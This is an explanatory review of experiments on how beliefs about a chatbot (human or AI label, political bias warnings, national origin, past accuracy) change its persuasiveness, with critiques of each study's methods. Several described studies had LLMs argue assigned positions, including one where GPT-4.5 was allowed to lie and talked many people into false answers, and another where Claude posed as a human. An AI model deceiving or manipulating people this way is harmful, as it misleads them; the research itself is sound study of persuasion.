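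People who believed they had faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than people who believed they had faced a human. Their odds of greater agreement were 37.4% higher (interval from 3.0% to 83.3% higher, P = 0.03). Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to give way to a machine because admitting defeat is less uncomfortable without a person on the other side, but they warn that the result is only a correlation.

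Participants guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI after the debate, so what the opponent wrote could have influenced their guesses. For example, a crisp, well-organised reply from GPT-4 might change a woman's mind and also make her think that a machine wrote it. Her guess would then be correlated with her change of mind without having caused it. Or she might notice that she is losing the argument and decide that only a machine could argue so well, in which case being persuaded caused the guess.

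The texts contained enough clues for this to happen. GPT-4 used more analytical language, while people wrote texts that were longer and easier to read, said "I" and "you" more often, and told more stories. Participants tended to attribute easy-to-read texts to humans (P = 0.04). In the preprint, they also tended to attribute texts with more first-person pronouns to humans, though this was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Any of these features could affect persuasion directly.

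Salvi and colleagues also re-estimated the effect of GPT-4 with personal data while holding participants' guesses about their opponent constant. The effect fell from 81.2% to 70.2% higher odds, a drop of about a tenth on the log-odds scale. They conclude that beliefs about the opponent cannot explain GPT-4's advantage, which they attribute to "the intrinsic capabilities of AI to generate better arguments".

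The first half of that conclusion is reasonable but weaker than it looks. A yes-or-no guess at the end of a debate only crudely records what someone believed during it, so controlling for the guess removes only part of any influence the belief had. Controlling for it can also introduce bias, because the debate affected the guess. The second half does not follow, because any effect that beliefs don't explain could come from tone, readability or brevity as well as better arguments, and nobody independently judged whether GPT-4's reasons were good.

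### Telling people who they are talking to

To find out how believing that an opponent is a person or an AI affects persuasion, researchers have to assign that belief. They can have a model write every reply and tell a random half of the participants that a person is writing. Both halves then face the same kind of opponent, so its style can't explain a difference between them. However, the experiment depends on a lie, which some participants won't believe.

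*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of such experiments, which Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite of the participant's view. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant.

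People who thought they were facing an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They explicitly disagreed less often, and used fewer negations, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their own position. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with a machine. Arguing makes people think of further reasons for their original view, which strengthens it. He gives the direction of each result but no sample sizes or effect sizes.

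This would be an unusual source effect. The AI could be more persuasive than a human without seeming more credible, because people do not bother to resist it.

### Chats about conspiracy theories

Two other teams assigned the partner's identity in conversations meant to weaken false beliefs, and neither found an advantage for the AI label.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against that belief with facts and evidence over two rounds. The researchers introduced the model to some of the 955 participants as an AI and to others as an "expert", and varied whether it wrote in a neutral or a human-like way.

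Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference (all p > 0.25). Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favoured a model without label or style effects by about 518,000 to 1.

That number combines the evidence against six additional terms in the losing model, which covered the label, the style and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. If each term contributed equally, the evidence against any one of them would be about nine to one. This is only moderate support for the absence of a label effect, and it depends on the prior assumptions about plausible effect sizes in the researchers' model.

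The label "expert" also did not convince everyone that they were talking to a person. In comments at the end, 45% of the people who had met an "expert" clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. So between 45% and 79% may have believed that they were talking to a person, and the average would show any effect of that belief at roughly half to four-fifths of its true size. Leaving out the people who suspected an AI still produced no significant difference, although excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. More people also dropped out of the expert condition (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had not changed their mind.

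Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tested the same idea on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They recruited British and American participants with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and predicted that an AI label would work better than a human one. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To support the deception, the team wrote backstories, delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Under both labels, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every reply from the same prompt, and a second copy of the model rewrote each reply in a human-like tone.

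Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and by about 12.9 points under the human label. It rose by 0.8 points in a control group that chatted about the fire department. The drop was 5.9 points larger under the human label than under the AI label (interval from 2.6 to 9.2), the opposite of what the team had predicted.

However, Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human. The AI-label group had no equivalent exclusion. The published statistics imply that about 182 people remained in the human-label group, so nearly a third had been removed. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would cut the human label's advantage from 5.9 points to about 1.7, a difference too small for this experiment to detect reliably. If they had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did,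 the advantage would be about 4 points.

The people who remained were similar to those removed in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more trusting. The researchers acknowledge that they might have kept the participants who were most easily influenced. They had also instructed the model to admit that it was an AI if asked, so participants suspicious enough to ask would have been especially likely to learn the truth and be removed from the analysis.

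### Why the experiments disagree

In all three sets of experiments a model wrote the replies under both labels, yet the results point in different directions.

| | Tomaino | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Matters of opinion, such as when to exercise | Conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs | COVID-19 conspiracy theories |
| Supposed human | Another participant | An expert | A student, a journalist or a trainee social worker |
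| More persuasive label | AI | No significant difference | Human |
| Arguing under the AI label | Less | No significant difference in argument connectives | No significant difference in self-reported counterarguing |

The supposed human differs between studies. People may feel free to contradict another participant, who is their equal, about morning exercise. They may be more reluctant to contradict an expert, whose word also carries more weight. Either effect would make the human label more persuasive in the study by Boissin and colleagues, and could have cancelled out an advantage for the AI. These effects explain the result of Ballot and colleagues less easily, because a communication student has little authority on vaccines. But participants who thought they were helping a student or trainee practise may have felt less under attack. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that their three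 characters may have seemed unusually neutral.

The topics differ as well. Anyone can think of another reason to exercise in the evening, so a participant who wants to argue can keep going. Someone who believes the government hid vaccine deaths may have nothing to say when the other side cites a specific study or figure. If people can't argue back whether their opponent is labeled a human or an AI, a reluctance to argue with machines will make little difference. None of the three teams tested this by using both kinds of topic in one experiment.

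Ballot and colleagues offer two explanations. Health matters more to people personally, and their experiment took place later, when disappointing experiences and bad publicity may have made people warier of chatbots. The first explanation seems to conflict with the elaboration likelihood model, which implies that people rely less on the source when an issue is important to them, so the researchers cite a theory that people who think carefully use the source as additional evidence. The second fits their participants' ratings of the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom and self-image than the supposed human. But Boissin and colleagues did not publish comparable ratings, so there is no evidence yet that opinions of chatbots changed between the two studies.

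A statistical analysis by Ballot and colleagues linked perceived neutrality to about 3.9 points of the human label's effect. But they measured neutrality after the conversation, so some of that link may come from persuasion affecting perceived neutrality.

Boissin and colleagues also mention a 2025 preprint by Goel and colleagues, in which messages correcting false claims were more persuasive when attributed to a human expert than to an AI. Together, these results don't show a general advantage for the AI label, though it may help when the alternative is an ordinary person and the subject is a matter of taste.

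### Testing the counterarguing account

Tomaino's explanation is that people believe an AI is hard to persuade, that this belief makes them argue less, and that arguing less makes them easier to persuade. The evidence is different for each of these three premises.

Tomaino reports pilot studies in which participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. When he and his colleague asked why, many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is hard-coded. These answers are direct evidence of what people believe, at least among his participants.

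The belief that AI can't be persuaded is often wrong. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read an LLM's statement on a controversial topic or debate the topic with one, and tracked the positions of both sides. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stated position moved substantially towards theirs. Both sides moved more when the chatbot had information about the participant. A chatbot instructed to persuade, as in Tomaino's experiments, might hold its position better. The explanation only requires people to hold the belief, but they may abandon it after enough experience with chatbots that give in. If so, the AI's advantage in persuasion should shrink as people use chatbots more.

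The best evidence for the second premise is an experiment in which participants learned that the AI could be persuaded. They argued with it more, which suggests that the belief affects how much people argue. The other two studies don't support the premise, though neither measured quite the same thing. Boissin and colleagues found that people used a slightly narrower vocabulary with the AI, but found no significant difference in their use of words that connect arguments. Ballot and colleagues asked participants whether they had found themselves thinking of disagreements or looking for flaws. Participants reported more counterarguing under the AI label, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06).

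These measures can diverge because a participant who types "interesting, tell me more" may be silently raising many objections. Tomaino's word counts show that people argued less openly with an AI, but not that they accepted more of what it wrote as they read it.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. If people argue less with an AI and are also persuaded more by it, both could follow from something else, such as a feeling that the machine knows more. Tomaino and Jung therefore changed conditions that should affect arguing and checked whether persuasion changed too:

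- When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank.
- When they gave participants the explicit goal of persuading their partner, the same thing happened.
- When they replaced the conversation with a one-way message that participants could not answer, the AI lost its relative advantage.

This is considerably stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened and persuasion changed as their explanation predicts. But each intervention may have changed more than the amount of arguing. An AI that can be talked out of its position may seem less sure of its facts, which could make it less persuasive even to someone who never argues. Giving people a goal to persuade makes them argue, but it may also commit them to their side before the conversation starts. The one-way message removes the partner's tailored replies as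 well as the participant's replies.

The one-way result fits the experiments with fixed text, where an AI label gave no advantage. It also suggests that the advantage depends on people writing their objections down. If people raised fewer silent objections to an AI, the advantage should have remained when they could only read the message.

The debates run by Salvi and colleagues also loosely fit the third premise, since everyone had to argue and most groups ended up more attached to the side they had defended. But no group met opposition without also arguing, so meeting opposition alone could have hardened their views.

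In a more direct test, researchers would tell all participants that they were talking to an AI, then randomly assign half to reply with objections and half with questions. If the people who objected changed their minds less, their beliefs about the AI could not be the reason. The interventions Tomaino describes make it likely that open arguing reduces persuasion, but they do not isolate its effect in this way.

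People may also choose not to argue with an AI without agreeing with it. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults chose what to do in a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. An AI then supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made people more confident, but a challenge did not significantly lower their confidence. People it challenged were more likely to see it as machine-like and unable to understand emotions. The study had no human partner for comparison, so it does not contradict Tomaino.

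### How conversational the AI is

People's idea of a partner can also change even when they know it is a machine. Liao and Sundar tested this in an experiment described in the Penn State University article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

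Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weakening of the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. People can hold this assumption alongside the usual machine heuristic, a bias in favour of computers. A chatbot that is good at conversation could therefore seem less cold without seeming less accurate.

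The experiment shows that style affected credibility, but it is less certain that the heuristic explains the effect, because conversational answers differ in other ways too. Sundar points out that they seem tailored to the user's question, and people might trust a tailored answer more without thinking differently about machines. The experiment also mainly measured how credible people found the chatbot, not how much their views on cancer treatment changed. Boissin and colleagues measured changes in belief in their conspiracy chats and found that a human-like style made no significant difference. However, their participants already believed the claims being argued against, while most people probably have no firm opinion about ginger.

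Liao and Sundar also tested ways for users to check the answers. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button to continue, some could click one if they wished, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and those who verified were less likely to accept the false claims. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it. People who choose to check are probably more sceptical to begin with, so the group that had to click gives a fairer estimate of the effect of checking.

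## Experiments that tell people an AI is foreign or politically biased

Most people who use a chatbot know that it is an AI, but they may disagree about which side it favours. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, note that Donald Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke", while some left-wing organisers want people to cancel ChatGPT. To test whether such suspicions affect persuasion, researchers can describe the same model differently to different people before they talk to it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. In another experiment, describing a model as Chinese rather than American made no detectable difference to its persuasiveness.

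### Warnings of political bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Participants rated their agreement with one such belief from 0 to 4, discussed it with ChatGPT (the GPT-4.1 model) for three rounds, and rated it again. Anyone who switched to the economists' view scored 0. The researchers instructed the model to argue for that view as persuasively as possible without making up evidence.

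Before the conversation, the researchers randomly showed each participant one of four screens:

- a blank screen
- a general notice that AI companies try to reduce bias but that no system is perfectly neutral
- a light warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so its answers might too
- a strong warning that added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photo of him with a politician from the other party

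Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right, but everyone talked to the same model.

| | Blank screen | Light warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in agreement with the misconception | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Share of the fall lost | | 23% | 28% |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | | 9% to 35% | 16% to 40% |

ChatGPT still changed many minds after the strong warning, but it was less persuasive than after the blank screen. Agreement fell by 0.86 points instead of 1.20, a 28% smaller drop. The share of people who ended with no agreement at all or took the opposite view was also about a third lower, at 22.1% compared with 34.4%.

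The 28% figure may understate the share of ChatGPT's effect that the strong warning removed. Everyone in the experiment agreed at least moderately with the misconception at the start, so some people would probably have given a lower answer the second time without any persuasion. The experiment had no control conversation to measure this change. If it accounted for 0.20 of the 1.20 points, ChatGPT's real effect was 1.00 point, and the strong warning removed 34% of it. The 0.34-point gap between the groups would stay the same.

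The general notice had almost no effect. People who read it ended up within 0.02 standard deviations of those who saw the blank screen. Participants apparently needed a reason to think the AI was biased against them, so a standard disclaimer that AI isn't perfectly neutral may do little to make people more cautious.

It is less clear that Altman's politics added anything. The two warnings differed by only 0.07 points, and each average has a standard error of 0.06, so chance could easily explain the difference.

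The warnings also reduced persuasion regardless of whether the participant's misconception matched their party's usual position. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left and then see it argue against rent control, which a left-leaning model would not be expected to do. Participants seem to have discounted whatever ChatGPT wrote. If they had compared the argument with the alleged bias, the warning should have had little effect in cases like this one.

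### How people resisted after a warning

People could resist a biased source by paying less attention, by brushing its evidence aside, or by arguing back. DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for all three in the transcripts. They counted participants' words, and had another LLM read pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. They calculated a score for each participant from about 30 comparisons per conversation, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

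After the strong warning, people wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they disengaged or became more dismissive. This would be surprising if "biased" worked as a simple cue in the elaboration likelihood model, because people who rely on a cue don't need to engage with the arguments. Extra scrutiny alone doesn't explain the result either, since careful readers should still accept good arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison favour motivated reasoning, in which people put effort into rejecting what they don't want to believe.

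This resembles Tomaino's finding that people who argue with a chatbot are harder to persuade, but the arguing may not have caused the resistance here. The light warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness almost as much without clearly increasing arguing. People ChatGPT was failing to persuade also had more to argue about, so their resistance could have caused the arguing.

The strong warning lowered participants' ratings of how persuasive ChatGPT had been by 0.31 standard deviations, but it lowered their trust in chatbots to give reliable information by only 0.10. People can evidently judge one conversation to be slanted without losing much trust in chatbots as a source of information.

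### An AI presented as American or Chinese

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether people resist an AI from a rival country. In April 2026, 403 American adults read about a new model, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. They then debated one of two statements with it for three rounds: "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security" or "Social Media Makes People Stupid". Both models were actually OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against the participant's initial view.

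After reading the description but before the debate, participants answered eleven questions about two kinds of trust: functionality trust, the belief that a system is competent and does its job, and human-like trust, the belief that it is honest and means well. This distinction resembles the one between expertise and trustworthiness in older research on source credibility.

The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations but left functionality trust unchanged. Hovland and Weiss couldn't separate these two qualities, so this experiment is a useful test of whether trustworthiness matters by itself.

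The label did not significantly affect how far attitudes shifted (p = 0.30). On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores are closer to the AI's position, the average participant moved from 25.4 to 35.8. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages attacked the AI or its origin, in similar proportions under both labels.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people treated the model as a tool, and that its apparent competence made up for their doubts about its intentions. That is plausible, but their data don't establish it. Functionality trust clearly predicted attitude change in only one of the four combinations of label and topic. In that group, people with more human-like trust changed their attitudes less, which nobody had predicted. Each group had only about 100 people, so both patterns could easily be due to chance.

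### How strong the evidence for "no difference" is

Liu and colleagues used equivalence tests to check whether any effect of the label was smaller than 0.28 standard deviations. They chose this bound because it was the smallest effect the experiment had a good chance of detecting.

They also calculated Bayes factors, in which values above 1 favour "no difference" over an effect of the label. In the table below, a p-value under 0.05 supports equivalence, and differences are absolute values in standard deviations. The differences for attitude change and objectivity are derived from the published F statistics.

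| Measure | Difference between labels | Equivalence test (p) | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality trust | 0.00 | 0.003 | 20.1 |
| Attitude change | 0.10 | 0.037 | 12.0 |
| Movement in views expressed during the chat | 0.00 | 0.003 | 20.1 |
| Concessions to the AI | 0.04 | 0.010 | 18.4 |
| Perceived objectivity | 0.12 | 0.063 | 9.0 |
| Anger | 0.19 | 0.189 | 3.1 |
| Counterarguments | 0.23 | 0.304 | 1.5 |

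Counterarguing was the least conclusive behavioural measure. Participants made fewer counterarguments against the "Chinese" model (d = −0.23), the opposite of what Liu and colleagues had predicted. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the equivalence test couldn't rule out a meaningful effect, and the Bayes factor of 1.5 was only weak evidence either way. Liu and colleagues nevertheless list counterarguing in their discussion as one of the behaviours that were statistically equivalent. The results for anger were also inconclusive.

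Even for attitude change, a fairly large effect could count as "equivalent". The average shift of 10.4 points was 0.59 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 17.6 points and the equivalence bound of 0.28 standard deviations is about 4.9 points. A Chinese label could therefore remove almost half of the AI's effect and still fall within the bound. Liu and colleagues treat the loss of human-like trust as real, though it was smaller than 0.28 standard deviations.

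The Bayes factors have a related weakness. Liu and colleagues used an approximation that treats very large effects of the label as plausible, so a small effect fits "no difference" better than it fits the alternative. If the Chinese label had cut attitude change by 28%, as the strong political warning did, the Bayes factor from the same formula with 403 participants would still have favoured no difference by about five to one.

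### Whether the two results conflict

Converting both results to standard deviations allows a rough comparison. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the fall of 1.20 points was 83.6% of a standard deviation, which makes one standard deviation about 1.44 points. The strong warning's effect of 0.34 points is then about 0.24 standard deviations, which is within the origin study's bound of 0.28. An effect as large as the partisan one could therefore have passed the origin study's equivalence test, so the two results may not conflict.

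The conversion has several limits:

- The partisan effect is itself uncertain. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for topic and initial agreement, puts it at 0.22 standard deviations with an interval from about 0.11 to 0.33, so the true effect could be larger than the bound.
- A standard deviation depends on the people and the scale. One study selected people who held a misconception and used a five-point scale, while the other recruited supporters and opponents of two statements and used a scale with six steps.
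- An effect that fits inside a bound is only possible, not likely. The observed difference between the American and Chinese labels was about 0.10. If the American label did slightly better, the data are compatible with a penalty of 0.24 for the Chinese one. If the Chinese label did better, a penalty that large is very unlikely, and the F statistic does not give the direction.

The transcripts provide some evidence that the label mattered less than the warning. Liu and colleagues had an LLM score how much each message agreed with the AI's position. On this measure, the two labels were equivalent within 0.20 standard deviations, a margin smaller than the partisan effect. But these scores correlated only modestly with how much people said they had changed their minds, and someone can concede a point in conversation without giving up their view.

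If the difference between the studies is real, an obvious possible explanation is what participants were told about the AI. The political warnings described a specific bias against the participant's own side, and the strong warning linked that bias to the politics of the man in charge. The origin study gave a flattering description of a "state-of-the-art" model and named only its country, so participants had to work out for themselves why a Chinese AI might be biased. Neither study told participants that the AI was deliberately misleading anyone.

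The debate itself would have given participants little reason to suspect a "Chinese" model of serving China's interests. The AI opposed whatever each participant believed, so it defended government surveillance to some people and attacked it to others, and neither position clearly serves China. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the label might matter more on trade or Taiwan, where China has something to gain. They also suggest that Americans may feel less hostile toward China than toward the opposing party.

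The tasks also differed. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT correct beliefs about how the economy works. Few people can check claims about deficits or rent control, so they have to trust the source to some degree. People can weigh an argument about surveillance against their own values without relying on the source as much. An experiment that tested both kinds of description on both kinds of topic could separate these explanations.

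### Missing comparisons and excluded participants

The origin study also had no control conversation. Participants started far from the AI's position, and some would probably have moved towards the middle when asked again, even without talking to the AI. This matters even for a null result, because if 4 of the 10.4 points were drift, the AI's real effect was 6.4 points, and the bound of 4.9 points would equal about three-quarters of it.

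Liu and colleagues also excluded 40 of their 443 participants because they couldn't recall the model's name or country. They had planned this in advance, and it ensures that everyone in the analysis knew the label. But the final sample had 181 people who talked to the "American" model and 222 who talked to the "Chinese" one (543 and 666 messages, at three per person). If the groups started out equal, nearly all of the excluded people came from the "American" group, perhaps because an American AI is less memorable.

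The people who remained in the American group may therefore have been more attentive than those in the Chinese group. If the 40 had moved 10 points less than everyone else, removing them would have raised the American average by nearly 2 points, about the size of the difference between the labels. DiGiuseppe and Robison avoided this problem by keeping people who forgot what they had read. Between 76% and 80% of their participants correctly recalled whether they had seen a warning and which kind, so the average effect probably understates the effect on people who took in the warning.

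### Chatbots that lean left or right

Unlike the experiments above, which changed only the description of the AI, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) changed the AI itself. It used two fact-checking chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One wrote from a left-wing perspective and searched left-leaning outlets, while the other wrote from a right-wing perspective and searched right-leaning outlets. Participants saw lists of example outlets, such as MSNBC and The Guardian for the left-wing chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-wing one, but no warning about bias. They rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale before and after asking a chatbot about them.

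In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans used both chatbots. When a chatbot correctly judged a headline, trust rose by 0.93 points for true headlines and fell by 0.78 for false ones. Participants also followed the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 points.

Political distance from the chatbot made little difference, except for true headlines that didn't suit the participant's politics. For those, a chatbot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than one that seemed moderate. For false headlines, He and colleagues found no such effect.

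This looks like a milder version of the partisan result, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the source because the two chatbots also cited different outlets and wrote different answers, and the right-leaning one was slightly less accurate. Participants rated each chatbot's politics after using it, so its answers could have affected those ratings. The fact-checks also came with sources people could inspect, which may have made the chatbot's own politics seem less important.

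In the second experiment, 293 people chose which chatbot to use. The left-leaning one was chosen by 88.8% of liberals, and the right-leaning one by 64.2% of conservatives. Outside an experiment, many people may therefore rarely talk to an AI they think leans the other way politically. Believing an AI is biased could then affect which one they use more than how they respond to it.

### Real company and model names

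Liu and colleagues invented both DiscoveryAI and ZhengheAI, so participants couldn't have had an opinion of either before the experiment. A real product already has a reputation and news coverage, and many people have used it. Most people warned about ChatGPT had presumably heard of it, but DiGiuseppe and Robison named the same product to everyone, so they couldn't measure the effect of the name itself.

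*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) surveyed users in China about real products. Its questions included whether people found the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek professional and reliable, and whether they would share their emotional state with it. These questions roughly cover both functionality and human-like trust. But they don't measure persuasion, and the Chinese label in the origin study lowered trust without a detectable effect on attitudes.

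Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) come closer to a direct test in *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of fact-checks by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Perplexity, an AI search service. On the social network X, users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. People may therefore respond to what they associate with a particular AI, such as its owner's politics, rather than to AI in general.

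The effect of a model's name is easier to isolate when all readers see the same fact-check and only some see the name. Comparing Grok's fact-checks with Perplexity's would also capture differences in their content, because the two models often disagree. When both judged the same post on X, they agreed only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other false.

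## Experiments that give an AI a record of being right or wrong

Someone who uses ChatGPT every day has seen some of its answers turn out right or wrong, so they can judge it by more than its name or its maker's politics. In most persuasion experiments, participants chat with an unfamiliar AI for a few minutes and don't find out whether its claims were true.

Jones and colleagues point out that studying only a single conversation could bias the results in either direction. It would understate how much a service can persuade people if they come to trust it with frequent use, and overstate it if they notice its mistakes and become more careful. The team therefore ran four experiments in which an advisor built up a record over several conversations before the one used to measure persuasion.

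### Advice on puzzle questions

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a helium balloon in a car moves forwards or backwards when the car accelerates (it moves forwards). The researchers had picked questions that people find hard, and students got about half of them right, no better than guessing.

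Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor". In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Participants read that the advisor might not always be correct.

The advisor's record came from the first four conversations, in which it argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never. After each conversation, participants answered the question again, and those in the feedback groups then saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always opposed the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers.

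Students received feedback in experiment 1 but not in experiment 2, and in both they were unsure about the fifth question. Experiment 3 randomly assigned feedback and made the advisor's task harder: it had to talk students out of a correct answer they held with 95% confidence on average. Experiment 4 recruited adults online, always gave feedback, and used either GPT-5 or another participant as the advisor. The table shows the share of people who switched to an LLM's answer in the fifth conversation.

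| Experiment | People | Feedback | Always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4 | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | |

With feedback, the advisor's record made a 46-point difference in experiment 3 (95% confidence interval roughly 29 to 63 points, calculated from the percentages and group sizes). Without feedback, the always-wrong advisor did slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.35, with an interval from about 30 points in its favour to 10 points against it). The record mattered significantly more with feedback than without (p < 0.001).

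In Experiment 1, the always-right advisor changed significantly more answers than the always-wrong one (p = 0.005), but the half-right advisor did not differ significantly from either (p = 0.086 and p = 0.081). Even after four wrong answers in a row, the always-wrong advisor persuaded 61% of students. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their answers.

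The advisor's record may have had some effect even without feedback. Jones and colleagues also measured how far people's confidence moved towards the advisor's answer. Based on their statistics, a perfect record without feedback could have increased this shift by as much as 13 points in experiment 2 and 10 points in experiment 3. With feedback, it increased the shift by 36 points in experiment 3. Students may have learned a little about the advisor by talking to it, but they learned far more from seeing the correct answers.

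### Whether a good record raises trust

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and "is lost rather than gained". In experiment 2, nearly 90% of students switched without ever learning whether the advisor had been right. In the first conversation of experiment 4, the LLM persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it.

A good record can do little to increase persuasion when almost everyone already follows the advice. In Experiment 3, fewer did, and feedback on the advisor's record had a larger effect. About 44% of students switched answers without feedback, compared with 67% after feedback that the advisor was always right and 21% after feedback that it was always wrong. Some of the rise may have occurred because the feedback also showed students that they had been wrong on two questions they had felt sure about, which could have made them more willing to give up a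 third answer.

Experiment 4 tested whether a good record increased persuasion. The LLM's success rate rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, but the increase was not significant. This comparison was biased against finding an effect, because the LLM defended a true answer in most of the first conversations but only half of the last ones. In a more balanced but unplanned comparison, the rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). A third version was not significant (p = 0.098). Studies with only one conversation may therefore understate how persuasive a reliable AI becomes, at least for users who can check its answers.

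### Static hints and human advisors

Half of the students in experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a single line in which "The LLM Assistant" named an answer without giving reasons. Only 17% of them switched answers, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so the LLM's arguments or its replies to objections made it much more persuasive.

The assistant's record also affected whether students followed these bare hints. With feedback, 25% of students followed hints from an always-right assistant and 6% followed hints from an always-wrong one. That 19-point gap is smaller than the 46-point gap for conversations, but the planned test, which compared odds, found no significant difference between the two effects (p = 0.57). A test on confidence found a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). Students may simply have learned that the LLM's answers were usually right, without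 developing any special trust by talking to it.

In experiment 4, people seeking advice ended up with their advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was an LLM and 65% of the time when it was a human. The odds were about 3.2 times as high with the LLM (interval from 2.4 to 4.2). These percentages cover all five conversations, including those where the advisor supported the answer the person already had, so they overstate how often people changed their minds.

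A good record also had a significantly larger effect for the LLM than for human advisors (p = 0.002). In the fifth conversation, 90% of people followed an LLM that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant. Nearly half of the people in the LLM group were there because no human partner had been available, but the results held when they were excluded.

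Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its past answers as a better guide to its next one. Or the human advisors may have undermined their own record by explaining correct answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a true answer, compared with about 5% for the LLM. One advisor claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Participants' ratings favour the second explanation, because participants noticed that the always-right human advisors made fewer errors but did not consider them more reliable.

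The researchers did not tell participants in experiment 4 whether their advisor was a person or an AI. Of those who talked to the LLM, 94% identified it as an AI, perhaps because its messages were about four times as long as a person's. Those who talked to a person did no better than chance, and 53% thought their advisor was an AI.

These guesses did not significantly predict persuasion. Among people with a human advisor, 51% of those who made one guess and 47% of those who made the other switched (p = 0.64). Only nine people mistook the LLM for a human, too few for a useful comparison. Salvi and colleagues found that people who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards its position. The advice experiment didn't reproduce that link, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. Almost everyone recognised the LLM, so knowing that it was an AI could still explain some of its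 lead over human advisors.

### Arguing for true and false answers

People would need feedback less if they could more easily recognize false arguments. To test how well they do this, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the truth of the LLM's answer did not depend on its record. The LLM persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when its answer was true and 71% when it was false (p = 0.011).

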